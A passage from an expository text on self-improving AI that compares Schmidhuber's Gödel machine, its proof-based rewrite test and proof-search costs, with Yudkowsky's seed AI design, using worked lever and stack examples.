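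Schmidhuber offers the theorem as an answer to the suspicion that his machine is greedy. A greedy search takes the first improvement it finds and can get stuck with it. Suppose a second lever gives 2 points a step, and the searcher needs another 200 steps to discover it. Any switch still takes 10 steps.

| What the machine does at step 100 | Points from then on |
|---|---|
| Switches to a program that presses the first lever and no longer searches | 890 |
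| Keeps the old software, discovers the second lever and switches at step 300 | 20 + 2 × 690 = 1,400 |
| Switches to a program that presses the first lever and keeps searching, then switches again | 200 + 2 × 680 = 1,560 |

A greedy machine that compared each rewrite with its present earnings would accept the first option, since 890 is far more than 90. A Gödel machine would reject it, because waiting is worth 1,400 and so the target theorem for that rewrite is false. The third option is better than waiting, so the machine can accept it if it finds a proof. But if the searcher needed only 20 more steps to discover the second lever, waiting would be better, by 1,742 points to 1,740.

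The theorem establishes less than the phrase "globally optimal" suggests. It compares a rewrite only with continuing one particular search, not with the best possible program. If a third lever paid 100 points a step but the searcher needed 5,000 steps to discover it, the machine would be dead by then, so the lever would make no difference to the comparison. Schmidhuber does say that the optimality is relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy. A machine with a bad searcher can therefore be right to accept a worse rewrite, because it has less to gain from more searching.

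The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Proofs are likely to be easier for small rewrites with near-term consequences. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that controls an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that setting off now is better than staying hungry, and leave the details for later. In other cases, mentioned in the first section, no rewrite is provably useful. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. Schmidhuber replies that such results are about infinite ranges of inputs, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

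*The Self-Improvement Problem* describes the Gödel machine as sound by construction and identifies the drawback. Given enough time, a program can list all provable improvements one after another, but no program can list all true ones. Any proof-based acceptance test therefore misses infinitely many real improvements. Some of them may be useless to a machine with only 1,000 steps left to run, and there is no general way to tell which.

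The weakest point in the theorem is its assumption about the axioms. The guarantee needs axioms that are true of the machine and its surroundings, or at least right about the probabilities, and consistency doesn't ensure this. For example, the axiom that the lever gives 1 point a step is consistent even if the lever is broken. A machine with that axiom would prove that it should switch, and would then press the broken lever for 890 steps.

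False axioms can also become inconsistent during the machine's life. Suppose an axiom states that a certain input is always 0, and state2theorem later records a 1. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including every target theorem, so the machine could "prove" that it should replace itself with useless code. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of this trouble. If an axiom gives the input a 99% chance of being 0, a 1 is unlikely but doesn't contradict the axiom.

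Even with true axioms, the guarantee covers only expected reward. The thermostat in the first section was right to accept a rewrite with a 10% chance of crashing, but a crash would still leave it worse off. Schmidhuber's claim that the machine "will never get worse than its initial problem solving strategy" therefore holds only on average and only if the axioms are right. That initial strategy also already spends part of its time searching for proofs. If the search never finds anything, the machine may well earn less reward than its problem solver would have earned with all the computing time.

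Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version, in which "≥" replaces ">" in the target theorem. The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse, and the optimality theorem guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting. This could help when a benefit is possible but hard to prove. For example, during an idle stretch when no reward is at stake, a machine might be able to prove that a faster version of some routine does no harm, but not that it will ever use the routine. The relaxed rule would also allow changes that do nothing, as long as making them loses no reward. A machine at the lever would not make such a change, because a pointless switch would lose it 10 points.

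### Rewrites that lead to further rewrites

A target theorem is about the next rewrite only, but utility is counted to the end of the machine's life, so it includes the effects of every later rewrite that the next one makes possible. The next rewrite may replace the proof searcher, and the new program could later do something destructive with no proof searcher of the original kind to prevent it. According to Schmidhuber, the machine has to take this into account before it makes the next rewrite, and he calls this one of the main points of the self-referential design.

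A rewrite that presses the first lever for 100 steps and then replaces itself with a program that earns nothing is worth 100 points. Never switching is worth 90, so the machine might accept this rewrite if waiting offered nothing better. But even with only the first lever available, waiting $d$ steps for a rewrite that stays at the lever is worth 890 − 0.9$d$ points, which is more than 100 for any wait of up to 877 steps. The machine would therefore accept the self-destructive rewrite only if the searcher needed almost all of the machine's remaining life to find a sound one.

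The theorem therefore allows a Gödel machine to delete parts of itself, but only if it first proves that doing so will raise its expected utility. In an environment that rewards nothing except pressing a lever as fast as possible, the machine may be right to delete its proof searcher and most of its other software. Schmidhuber thinks that in most cases it will instead speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it generates proofs.

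The same reasoning removes the need for the endless series of program pools in Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis, where each level of learning needed a higher one to improve it. A Gödel machine needs only one level because the same test applies to every rewrite, whether it changes how the machine acts, how it searches for rewrites, or how it searches for better ways of searching. The test is whether the rewrite increases the machine's expected reward over the rest of its life. In the Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber describes all the "meta" levels as collapsing into a single one.

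Suppose that at step 100 the searcher proposes a rewrite that doubles its own speed and leaves the old policy alone. The switch takes 10 steps. The machine then needs 100 steps instead of 200 to discover the second lever, and another 10 to switch to it, which leaves 780 steps at 2 points each. With the 10 points that the old policy earns during the search, the total is 1,570. The rewrite earns no points directly, but it is worth more than keeping the old software (1,400) and slightly more than going to the first lever while searching at the old speed (1,560). Because the machine measures everything in future reward, it can compare a better search with a better policy.

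The success-story algorithm also gave early changes credit for later ones, but only after the reward had arrived. A Gödel machine has to establish the credit in advance, which is much harder. The example assumes that the searcher will discover the second lever after 200 steps, but a real machine would have to prove something about discoveries it has not yet made. It would also have to show that the new program will accept only good rewrites. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, is an obstacle to the obvious argument that the new program will also demand a proof. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that the theorem might be a theoretical hurdle for his own implementation.

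## How a seed AI was meant to improve itself

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". It would understand what each of its parts contributes to its thinking, see how a part could work better, and write the new code. A Gödel machine does not need this understanding, because a proof is enough to justify a rewrite.

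### Evolution as design without intelligence

Yudkowsky described evolution as the extreme case of design by trial and error, in which the designer's intelligence is zero. Mutations make tiny changes at the lowest level of the genetic code, and recombination shuffles genes at random. Selection acts on the whole organism, so a useful mutation can disappear along with an otherwise unhealthy animal. It also reflects only the conditions past organisms met, and nothing in the process predicts whether they will last. Evolution still produced eyes and brains because it had a very long time.

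Evolution's lack of intelligence matters most when several changes have to happen together. A mutation spreads only if it is useful straight away, so evolution almost never produces a pair of changes that help together but do harm separately. Yudkowsky's example is the code by which DNA specifies proteins. Its 64 three-letter codons stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many are redundant. Giving a redundant codon to a new amino acid would allow new proteins. But that codon already occurs throughout the genome, so the switch would wreck the proteins that depend on it unless millions of other changes happened at once.

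Programs have the same problem on a smaller scale. A program can store a stack in at least two ways. In a linked list, each entry can be anywhere in memory and is stored with the address of the entry below it. In an array, the entries fill consecutive cells and the program keeps count of them. Suppose a program uses a linked list but would be faster with an array, and has one routine for adding entries and another for removing them. If a random edit converts only the first routine, the second looks for an address that isn't there and the program crashes. If each conversion has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any trial, both occur together about once in a trillion trials. Testing doesn't help, because the half-converted program fails every time. A programmer would change both routines at once, because she knows they work together to return the newest entry first.

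Yudkowsky granted that evolution can partly get around this. Some genes control large structures, so a single mutation can change many parts in a coordinated way, and organisms may become easier to improve over time. He did not think this could replace a designer who plans several changes together.

Yudkowsky therefore gave evolution only a small role in a seed AI. In a 1998 message, he objected to calling a self-improving AI "evolving", since it neither reproduces nor mutates at random. He proposed to evolve only small components, because evolution needs a large population and he did not expect to have the computing power for a thousand competing AIs. In the 2002 paper, he also allowed evolution for small, separate tasks with a clear score. But he saw no reason to leave machine intelligence out of the design process, since anyone building an AI will have at least a little of it to work with.

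### From self-observation to new code

To improve itself on purpose, an AI needs a model of its own thinking. Yudkowsky approached this by asking when an AI, which he named Aisa, could legitimately use the word "I". He distinguished four degrees of contact between a model and the thing it describes, and they apply to Aisa's model of itself as follows:

1. Sensory: Aisa notices when it uses a heuristic, in what context, and what happens next.
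2. Predictive: from these observations, it forms expectations about when it will use the heuristic and how well it will work.
3. Decisive: the predictions are good enough for Aisa to choose between heuristics by their likely results.
4. Manipulative: Aisa can start from the result it wants and work back to an action that will produce it. For example, it may find that extra computing power for one process leads to useful thoughts in certain situations, and then supply that power whenever such a situation comes up.

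Aisa could also predict what a similar AI, Aileen, will do, but Aisa's own future actions depend on what Aisa decides. If a plan has three necessary steps, the first is worth taking only if Aisa expects to carry out the other two. Likewise, in a rewrite with several parts, converting the routine that adds entries to the stack makes sense only if Aisa will go on to convert the one that removes them.

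So far Aisa can change how it uses its heuristics, but not the code beneath them. To change that code, it has to connect a purpose with particular lines. Yudkowsky called this kind of understanding "holonic", after the writer Arthur Koestler's word for something that is both a whole made of parts and a part of something larger. In Yudkowsky's example, a bicycle designer wants good transport, which requires fast propulsion, which requires something that pushes on the ground. This leads to a wheel, and then to spokes and tyres, which the designer can specify directly.

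An AI could work down to its own code in the same way. Suppose it often needs to find which of 1,024 stored concepts fits what it is looking at, and it compares them one at a time, which takes about 512 comparisons on average. Its goal is to think better, and one way to do that is to find the right concept faster. A better algorithm would use questions that each rule out half of the remaining concepts, a method Yudkowsky mentions in an endnote. Ten questions are then enough, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. To turn this algorithm into code, the AI must rewrite both the routine that looks up concepts and the routine that stores them, since new concepts now have to be filed under the right answers.

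This is again a coordinated change, and the AI can make it because it knows what both routines are for. Before trying the rewrite, it also has a reason to expect it to work and knows what could go wrong. If the questions are badly chosen, the AI will find concepts quickly, but the wrong ones.

Yudkowsky thought an AI might outdo people at programming before it matched them in general, because he expected it to have several advantages. He compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex, who has to work out where to put each pixel, one at a time. An AI could have a special sense for code, which he called a codic modality, and perceive the structure of a program as directly as people perceive shapes. It would also not get bored, and its processors could carry out billions of steps a second, whereas a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second.

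It would begin with much less. A weak AI can understand only simple things, and its own design is not simple. Yudkowsky therefore expected it to start with small parts of itself, using clear measures of performance that the programmers supplied. In the 2001 milestones, Yudkowsky divided the work into three stages, and the source of the rewrites changes from one to the next:

- While the programmers are still trying to build general intelligence, self-modification is unintelligent. Heuristics modify other heuristics in the background, as they did in Eurisko.
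- The AI then begins to use its general intelligence on itself. It learns to understand design and replaces the code its programmers wrote with machine code of its own.
- Finally, the AI's skills, especially in design, rise to the human level, or it gets more hardware. The programmers now do more teaching than programming.

The stages overlap. As soon as the AI can form simple thoughts, it can use them where it previously relied on fixed code.

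### Self-encapsulation

When an AI improves one of its parts, the AI becomes a partial cause of that part. Yudkowsky called this self-encapsulation. It matters because if the AI gets smarter, that cause improves too.

For example, the programmers first write a routine that looks up concepts by one-by-one comparison. The AI then replaces that comparison with ten questions. Later the programmers improve another component, such as the AI's ability to plan, and the smarter AI re-examines the lookup routine. It may now find a way to reduce each concept to a short code that leads almost directly to a match. The programmers' work on planning has then improved the lookup routine, even though they didn't edit that routine again.

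This second improvement may not lead to a third. If the AI has rewritten only a few small parts, the indirect gains will be small compared with what the programmers achieve directly. These gains grow as the AI takes over more of its own design, because each increase in intelligence then gives it more parts to reconsider.

Yudkowsky also answered the objection that an intelligence cannot improve itself because this would be circular. In his theory, intelligence is the joint product of many subsystems, none of which is intelligent in the same sense, whereas the objection treats it as one indivisible thing. The AI can use its full intelligence to improve one subsystem, such as concept lookup, much as it would improve any other program, so it never has to tackle "itself" as a single task. This makes the whole more intelligent, and the AI can then turn to another subsystem.

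### Weak and strong self-improvement

Improvements can make further improvements easier even when nothing rewrites its own code. Human culture, for example, has grown faster and faster because the more people know, the easier it is to learn more. To separate such cases from a seed AI, Yudkowsky divided every process of improvement into an improver and the content it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly the same while improvements to the content make further ones easier. In strong self-improvement, changes to the content also make the improver more intelligent.

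| Process | Improver | Content | Does the improver get better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution of the human line | Mutation and selection | Genes | No |
| Growth of culture | Human brains | Knowledge | Hardly at all |
| Seed AI | The AI's intelligence | Its own code, concepts and skills | Yes |

A Gödel machine that speeds up its proof searcher also improves itself strongly in this sense. Culture is harder to classify than the definitions suggest, because writing, mathematics and the scientific method are knowledge but have also made people much better at finding things out. Yudkowsky counted culture as weak self-improvement because the human brain has hardly changed in fifty thousand years. Whether a process is weak or strong therefore depends partly on what one counts as part of the improver.

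Yudkowsky allowed that strong self-improvement might not be fast. Culture grew exponentially because a powerful intelligence was at work from the start. A seed AI starts with a very weak one, so its progress may be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, had already described the feedback in terms of intelligence, efficiency and power. Power is the computing hardware available, and efficiency is how much intelligence the AI's code gets out of it. Power changes little in the short term, so the feedback is mainly between intelligence and efficiency. A smarter AI writes more efficient code, which in turn makes the AI smarter.

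Whether this continues depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. Yudkowsky gave no figures, but a constant ratio shows the idea. If the first improvement adds $g$ to the AI's intelligence, and every gain leads to another one $k$ times as large, the total is

$$g + gk + gk^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-k} \qquad \text{for } 0 \le k < 1$$

The AI ends up with twice the original gain when $k$ is 0.5 and ten times the original gain when $k$ is 0.9. When $k$ is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else, such as a shortage of hardware, stops them. Yudkowsky said that an AI had "bottlenecked" when more intelligence brought almost no further efficiency. He used the term "Transcend Point" for the place where the gains become self-sustaining.

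In another message that year, Yudkowsky argued that a seed AI would advance in sharp snaps separated by bottlenecks, and would advance slowly only when people helped it or gave it more power. He reasoned that a gain either sustains the reaction or doesn't. But an AI with a ratio of 0.9, which can't sustain the reaction, still gets ten times its first improvement in total. And if each round takes longer than the last, progress can be slow even with a ratio above 1. By 2002 he was more cautious, and wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would go.

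The philosopher Max More doubted that AI would move quickly from the human level to far beyond it. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection he had received, and he strengthened it by adding that all people have roughly the same intelligence, so perhaps every kind of mind gets stuck near that level. He replied that a genetically controlled process wires people's neurons, and this process does not become more capable when the person becomes more intelligent, so human brains are not self-improving systems that got stuck.

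He expected a seed AI to get stuck earlier, on its own architecture, the way its parts fit together. An AI that does not understand its architecture can make its existing routines faster but can't design new abilities. Once it understood its architecture, he thought, it would probably keep improving without hitting another bottleneck, though he admitted that this was "just a guess".

### The epochs of understanding and self-improvement

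The 2002 paper breaks the approach to strong self-improvement into epochs. Yudkowsky kept several sequences apart, because an AI may understand its code well and still contribute little that its programmers could not have done better. One sequence describes how deeply the AI understands code:

1. It can change code only in ways that leave the algorithm as it was. This is what an optimising compiler does when it translates a program into machine instructions and looks for faster instructions with the same effect. It might speed up a stack stored as a linked list, but the stack would remain a linked list.
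2. It can change the algorithm to fit a simple idea of what the code is for. It understands what a linked-list stack and an array stack have in common, so it can replace one with the other. In 2002, Yudkowsky thought existing AI could not do this unaided, which is no longer true of coding agents.
3. It can connect simple measures of its own thinking with particular algorithms. The measures might be how quickly it cues a concept and how useful the concept turns out to be. The AI can now invent and test new algorithms, though they may be worse than the old ones.
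4. It understands intelligence as the product of the whole system. It can trace a connection from its general idea of intelligence, through what it observes of its own thinking, to its source code and stored data. It can therefore invent a new mental process and fit it in with the rest.

Another sequence describes how the AI finds improvements and why it runs out of them.

| Epoch | How the AI finds improvements | What limits it |
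|---|---|---|
| 1 | It applies a few rigid routines everywhere | Once it has applied them all, nothing is left to do |
| 2 | It searches, and more computing power sometimes finds more | Each further gain costs several times as much as the last, and only certain kinds of improvement are possible |
| 3 | It is skilled enough to see many possible improvements at any time | Only its programmers can make it smart enough to see new kinds of design |
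| 4 | Some of its improvements make it smarter or more creative, and so reveal new kinds of design | Progress stops if the new designs do not lead to still others |

The limit in the second epoch is severe. If a search has ten options at every step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computing power, so a millionfold increase allows only six more steps.

The difference between the third and fourth epochs matters most for recursive self-improvement. An AI in the third epoch could keep making small improvements to itself for years without ever getting better at finding large ones. Its programmers would still have to supply the ideas that made it more intelligent.

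Yudkowsky also described how the AI and its programmers would share the work of improving it. At first the AI adds no more than an ordinary compiler would. Next it can improve a few components, which is useful mainly for showing the programmers its progress. Later it does a large part of the work, while the programmers still have nearly all the important ideas. In the last epoch he listed, both make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time. He deliberately ended the list there because AI researchers treated anything further as taboo, but he added that the AI would obviously go on to match the programmers, overtake them, and eventually be able to continue without them.

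The epochs help to describe how far a system has progressed, but they offer little guidance on how to reach the next one. They also have no thresholds that would let two observers agree on which epoch an AI has reached. Until the fourth epoch, the important steps come from the programmers.

### How the AI would judge its own rewrites

In September 1998 the programmer Hal Finney asked what "better" means when one machine designs a better machine. If the only standard is skill at designing the next machine, the series could become very good at that and useless for anything else. He also asked how anyone can judge an intelligence greater than their own.

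Yudkowsky replied that a seed AI redesigns itself one module at a time rather than designing a whole new AI, and that modules have simple standards, such as speed, depth of search and scores on toy problems. For example, a new chess module could play against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world champion in 1997. In his view, the ability of the whole AI is its ability to redesign modules, so judging the whole AI also rests on measurements in the end. As for judging a greater intelligence, he wrote that "the intelligence evaluates itself."

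This is the nearest thing to an acceptance test in the early texts. It works for a module with a self-contained job, such as playing chess. It works less well for concept lookup, because a routine that returns worse concepts faster scores higher on speed but may make the AI less intelligent. A module that searches more deeply may also use up time that other modules need. Someone has to weigh how these changes affect the whole AI, and once the AI is more capable than its programmers, it has to do this itself. If the part that weighs these effects is faulty, the same fault can affect how the AI judges a repair.

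Yudkowsky expected mistakes, but he thought an AI that went down a dead end could always retrace its steps. To do this, the AI has to keep its old versions, and its new version has to recognise the dead end. The success-story algorithm had a fixed rule for when to go back, which the program could delay but not rewrite. Yudkowsky described no such rule for a seed AI, although he put the goal system off limits at first.

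By 2002 Yudkowsky had at least stated what the AI should aim for, using expected utility, which counts an event's value in itself plus the weighted values of the later events it may lead to. A faster lookup routine has no value in itself, so it is worth having only if it leads to something that does, and it won't if it finds the wrong concepts.

A seed AI would estimate these utilities, whereas a Gödel machine needs a proof. Where the consequences are too remote to follow, it would use rules of thumb, such as that saving memory usually helps. Yudkowsky didn't specify how sure the AI should be before it acts, or what it should do when a measurement contradicts its judgement. The Gödel machine specifies a test for accepting rewrites but leaves out the understanding that was supposed to produce them, although the LessWrong entry on seed AI calls it a rigorous specification of such a system.

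The texts are no more precise about understanding. In 1999 Rob Harris, another member of the mailing list, asked how a program could be made to "understand" its source code and what the word meant. Yudkowsky answered only with a link to a section of his design document, headed "Representing, Noticing, Understanding, and Inventing". Three years later he described his theory as "a descriptive rather than a constructive account" of how intelligence divides into parts. The theory explains what an AI must know to think of halving the list of concepts, but it gives no algorithm for coming up with the idea.

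Yudkowsky didn't think a formal rule could supply what was missing. In his view, an AI studies its own design the same way it studies any other complicated system, so judging a rewrite is like judging any other design. A programmer who converts a stack to an array usually has no proof that the program will be better. She knows what the stack is for, tests the new version and checks for problems elsewhere. An AI with general intelligence could do this for its own code as well as other people's. Without general intelligence, it would propose few good rewrites, and even a perfect acceptance test would mostly be rejecting bad ones.

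This is why Yudkowsky spent most of the paper on general intelligence and called recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He allowed that general intelligence might not be strictly necessary, since evolution had managed without it, but he saw no way to make an unthinking process like that respect human morality. He also argued that general intelligence would be enough. If people can build an AI as capable as themselves, it would be strange if that AI could never learn to improve its own code, a task its builders had already mastered.

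The argument supports the claim that such an AI could find improvements, but it doesn't show that the AI's judgement would stay reliable through a long series of them. If the AI judges 99.9% of its rewrites correctly and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites without accepting a bad one is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. It could correct many of its mistakes later, as programmers do, but only if none had damaged the judgement it needs to notice them.

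## The cost of finding a proof

A Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only after finding a proof, so it doesn't have to rely on its own judgement. The search for a proof takes time in which the machine could be earning reward. Schmidhuber designed an initial search whose running time has a guaranteed limit, but that limit includes a constant large enough to determine whether the machine ever rewrites itself.

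### Bias-Optimal Proof Search

The most direct way to search is to write out every possible proof in order of length. Search time then grows exponentially with proof length, because each extra symbol multiplies the number of candidates. Schmidhuber instead searches through proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a long proof. For example, a program can prove where the instruction pointer will be a thousand steps from now with just a loop that applies the same axiom a thousand times.

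His method, Bias-Optimal Proof Search, adapts the Levin search that solved the largest maze in the 1997 experiments. It starts by giving every program $w$ a probability $P(w)$. These probabilities are the "bias", a guess made in advance about which programs will be useful. If the language has $K$ instructions and all are equally likely, a program of $l(w)$ instructions has probability $K^{-l(w)}$. The search then works in phases numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase $i$ it does the following:

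1. It takes every program whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$.
2. It runs each of them for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps, or until the program halts or fails.
3. It erases whatever the program wrote in the scratch area and moves on to the next.

For example, a program with probability 1/8 might need 5 steps to write its proof. It first runs in phase 3, for one step, then gets 2 steps in phase 4, 4 in phase 5 and 8 in phase 6, where it finishes.

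The general bound follows from the same reasoning. A program that needs $f$ steps finishes in the first phase for which $2^i P(w) \ge f$, or $2^i \ge f/P(w)$. Since $2^i$ doubles from one phase to the next, it is still below $2f/P(w)$ in that phase. No program in the language is the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and phase $i$ runs programs for at most $2^i$ steps altogether. All the phases up to that point take less than twice as long as the last one, so

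$$\text{total steps} < 2 \cdot 2^i < \frac{4f}{P(w)}$$

In the example, $f/P(w)$ is 40 and the six phases take at most 126 steps. Erasing takes at most about as long as running, so the total time remains of the order of $f/P(w)$.

Schmidhuber states this result in O() notation, which ignores constant factors. Since $1/P(w)$ does not depend on how hard the problem is, it counts as a constant, and the search has the best possible order of complexity. He admits that this is a limited kind of optimality.

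The constant is enormous even for short programs. With 20 instructions to choose from, there are $20^{10}$ programs of length ten, so each has a probability of about $10^{-13}$. If one of them writes the required proof in a million steps, the search needs about $10^{19}$ steps. A computer running a billion steps a second could run the right program in a thousandth of a second, but would need about 300 years to find it. If the program had one more instruction, the search would take 20 times as long, which is more than 6,000 years.

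Programmers can shorten the search by supplying knowledge in advance. Suppose they guess correctly that five of the ten instructions will occur together, and add that block to the language as a 21st instruction. The program is then six instructions long, and there are about 86 million programs of that length, which shortens the search by a factor of about 120,000. Schmidhuber ends his report by asking which generally useful theorems programmers should add to the axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

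### Learning from earlier searches

If the first rewrite leaves the proof searcher in place, the searcher can use its first success to speed up the next search. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a method that stores every successful program and spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest one. It spends the other half on new programs, which can also copy or call the stored code. The method is at most about eight times slower than an ideal search that never gives a program more than its fair share of the time.

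He tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Thirty disks take more than a billion moves, but a short program that calls itself can generate them all. The search had 71 instructions to choose from and failed to get beyond three disks in a week on a personal computer.

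Schmidhuber then gave the search 30 easier tasks before Hanoi, which were to write some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. The search found a general solution to these within about 0.3 days, and a general solution for Hanoi about three days later. The Hanoi program began with three instructions that raised the probabilities of the instructions in the stored solution to the easier tasks. The other seven instructions, which solved Hanoi, would have had a probability of about $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$ without the first three. All ten together had a probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$, even though the program was longer. Schmidhuber estimated that the easier tasks had made the search about 1,000 times faster, and that it would otherwise have taken several years.

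A Gödel machine looking for its first target theorem has no earlier success of this kind to build on. The experiment also depended on Schmidhuber choosing a series of easier tasks. The method can't generate such a series, and he warned that a badly chosen one can take longer to solve than the final task alone.

Faster hardware would not help for long. Schmidhuber calculated that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the limits set by physics, might need a minute to find a new 200-bit program that runs for $10^{20}$ steps. He expected 300-bit programs of this type to remain impossible to find for centuries. In a language with 20 different instructions, programs of 200 and 300 bits are about 46 and 69 instructions long.

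### Fixed provers and their constants

Marcus Hutter, also at IDSIA, had already designed two general problem solvers that search for proofs. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from a program that solves a problem slowly, such as the usual method for multiplying two tables of numbers. His algorithm, known as HSEARCH, divides its time between three processes. One gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs, collecting programs that provably compute the same thing within a provable time limit. Another 10% goes to working out those limits for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest limit so far. The total time for an input $x$ satisfies

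$$time(x) \le 5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot time_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here $p$ can be any program with the required proof, even one that nobody has discovered yet, and $t_p(x)$ is its time limit. The middle term is the time needed to calculate that limit, multiplied by a constant. When inputs are large and the limit is quick to calculate, HSEARCH therefore takes only about five times as long as the best time limit anyone could prove.

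The last term, $c_p$, is the time needed to find the proof. It grows slightly faster than $2^l$, where $l$ is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as a line and a half of text, it exceeds $10^{300}$ steps. Schmidhuber quotes Leonid Levin, the inventor of Levin search, on such large numbers: "Only math nerds would consider $2^{500}$ finite." Hutter conceded that the size of $c_p$ "somewhat spoils" the practical use of the algorithm.

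The other design is AIXI(t,l), the agent that the Gödel machine abandoned in favour of a lever in an earlier example. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, first defined an ideal agent that takes every computable environment into account, which no computer can do. AIXI(t,l) considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per action. As *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains, it runs all of them and picks the best output, using each program's rating of itself. Because a bad program could rate itself highly, AIXI(t,l) first goes through all proofs up to a length $L$ and keeps only the programs that provably never overstate their expected reward.

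| Method | Main cost | Can it improve its own proof search? |
|---|---|---|
| HSEARCH | A constant that grows exponentially with the length of the proof | No |
| AIXI(t,l) | About $L \cdot 2^L$ steps once, then about $t \cdot 2^l$ for every action | No |
| Gödel machine | About $f/P(w)$ steps for the first rewrite | Yes, after proving that the change is worthwhile |

Schmidhuber considers the last column the main advantage of his design. A fixed prover's constant never changes, and he puts typical values far above $10^{1000}$. The prover in a Gödel machine is ordinary software, so the machine can replace it with a better one. The machine also needs to prove only what affects its utility, whereas HSEARCH has to prove a program correct for every possible input, even if it will use only one.

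A faster prover alone would make little difference, since doubling its speed only reduces $10^{19}$ steps to $5 \times 10^{18}$. Changing the probabilities can help far more. If the right program uses only 4 of the 20 instructions, and the searcher gives those four almost all the probability, there are about a million serious candidates instead of $10^{13}$, and the search takes ten million times fewer steps.

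The Hanoi program changed its probabilities in much the same way, but the search could try the change and see that it worked. A Gödel machine must prove that such a change will help before making it, and it has to find this proof with the old, slower searcher. A machine that runs for $10^{17}$ steps will stop long before it finds a proof that takes $10^{19}$ steps to find. Schmidhuber is right about what a self-rewriting prover can do, but the benefit begins only after the first rewrite.

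### Would the machine ever make its first rewrite?

To prove a target theorem, the machine has to show that switching beats everything its present program might do later, including whatever its search might discover. In a discussion of *AI reflection problem*, a post on LessWrong, one commenter argued that the first rewrite would therefore probably "look like an immediate jump to optimality". The commenter agreed that a machine with a lever could find such a rewrite, but saw no reason why the search should ever succeed in environments where no program can compute the best strategy, or where the axioms are too weak to prove that it is best.

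In the lever example, the machine has 900 steps left and earns 0.1 points a step, any switch takes 10 steps, and nothing earns more than 1 point a step. If it finds a rewrite that would earn 0.9 points a step but end the search, switching now is worth 0.9 × 890 = 801 points. If the current searcher would discover the 1-point lever after $d$ more steps, waiting is worth 890 − 0.9$d$, which is more than 801 for any $d$ up to 98. To justify switching, the machine must therefore prove that its searcher will not discover the lever in the next 98 steps. With 900,000 steps left, it would have to rule out the discovery for almost 100,000 steps. Often the quickest way to learn what a search will find is to run it, which means delaying the switch anyway.

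Schmidhuber replies that limited rewrites are often easier to justify than total ones, and that the machine only has to prove which utility is larger. Suppose the 0.9-point rewrite leaves the searcher running. The new program then discovers anything the old one would have discovered after $d$ steps, but 10 steps later because of the switch. If later rewrites work just as well after this delay, the delay lowers the total score by at most 10 points. Meanwhile, the new program scores an extra 0.8 points on each of the $d$ steps.

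Switching is therefore better whenever 0.8$d$ is more than 10, or from $d$ = 13 upwards. The machine now has to rule out a discovery only in the next 12 steps, which is easy if writing out a proof takes longer than that. It doesn't need to know how valuable later discoveries are, because both options include them. So the first rewrite doesn't have to install the best possible strategy. But if a rewrite changes the searcher, the two searches may discover different things, and the value of later discoveries no longer cancels out of the comparison. The machine then also has to establish that it can trust the new prover.

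Schmidhuber also answers the objection from Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding what arbitrary programs compute. He accepts that a machine may be able to prove useful only those improvements that are trivial by Rice's strict standard. But many respected theorems about machine learning are also trivial by that standard, so it has little to do with what scientists consider trivial. His point about limited lifetimes matters more. A computer can always find out what a program with known inputs does in its first million steps by running it for that long. For a machine with a limited life, the problem is usually how long an answer takes to compute, rather than whether one exists.

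He is less convincing when he says that people can't do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. Programmers make useful changes without proofs all the time. Another commenter on *AI reflection problem* gave the example of RSA, a widely used encryption method. Nobody has proved that RSA is unbreakable, so a Gödel machine could not justify using it even tentatively. The machine can assign probabilities to events in its surroundings, but a further comment pointed out that it cannot assign them to unproved mathematical statements. Its programmers could supply the missing judgement themselves by adding an axiom that an attacker has only a tiny chance of breaking RSA within ten years.

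The commenter who raised the first-rewrite objection also proposed a simpler machine with a fixed prover, M, and a separate program, O, that acts in the world. Whenever M proves that another program has higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with that program and keeps searching. If a fully self-modifying machine would need a century to find its first rewrite, M could find a self-modifying O in the same time. The commenter thought this design would keep most of the speed-up and be much easier to analyse.

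M compares two versions of O, so it doesn't have to predict its own search, but it can act too early. In the earlier example with two levers, a machine 20 steps away from discovering the better lever scored 1,742 points by waiting and 1,740 by switching at once. M would switch at once. The two-point difference hardly matters, but the loss could be far larger if a rewrite had irreversible effects. Someone else asked whether M would still have to reason about itself, because O might modify M. The proposal had already described a related weakness, which is that O could destroy M's hardware by accident.

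### What Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built

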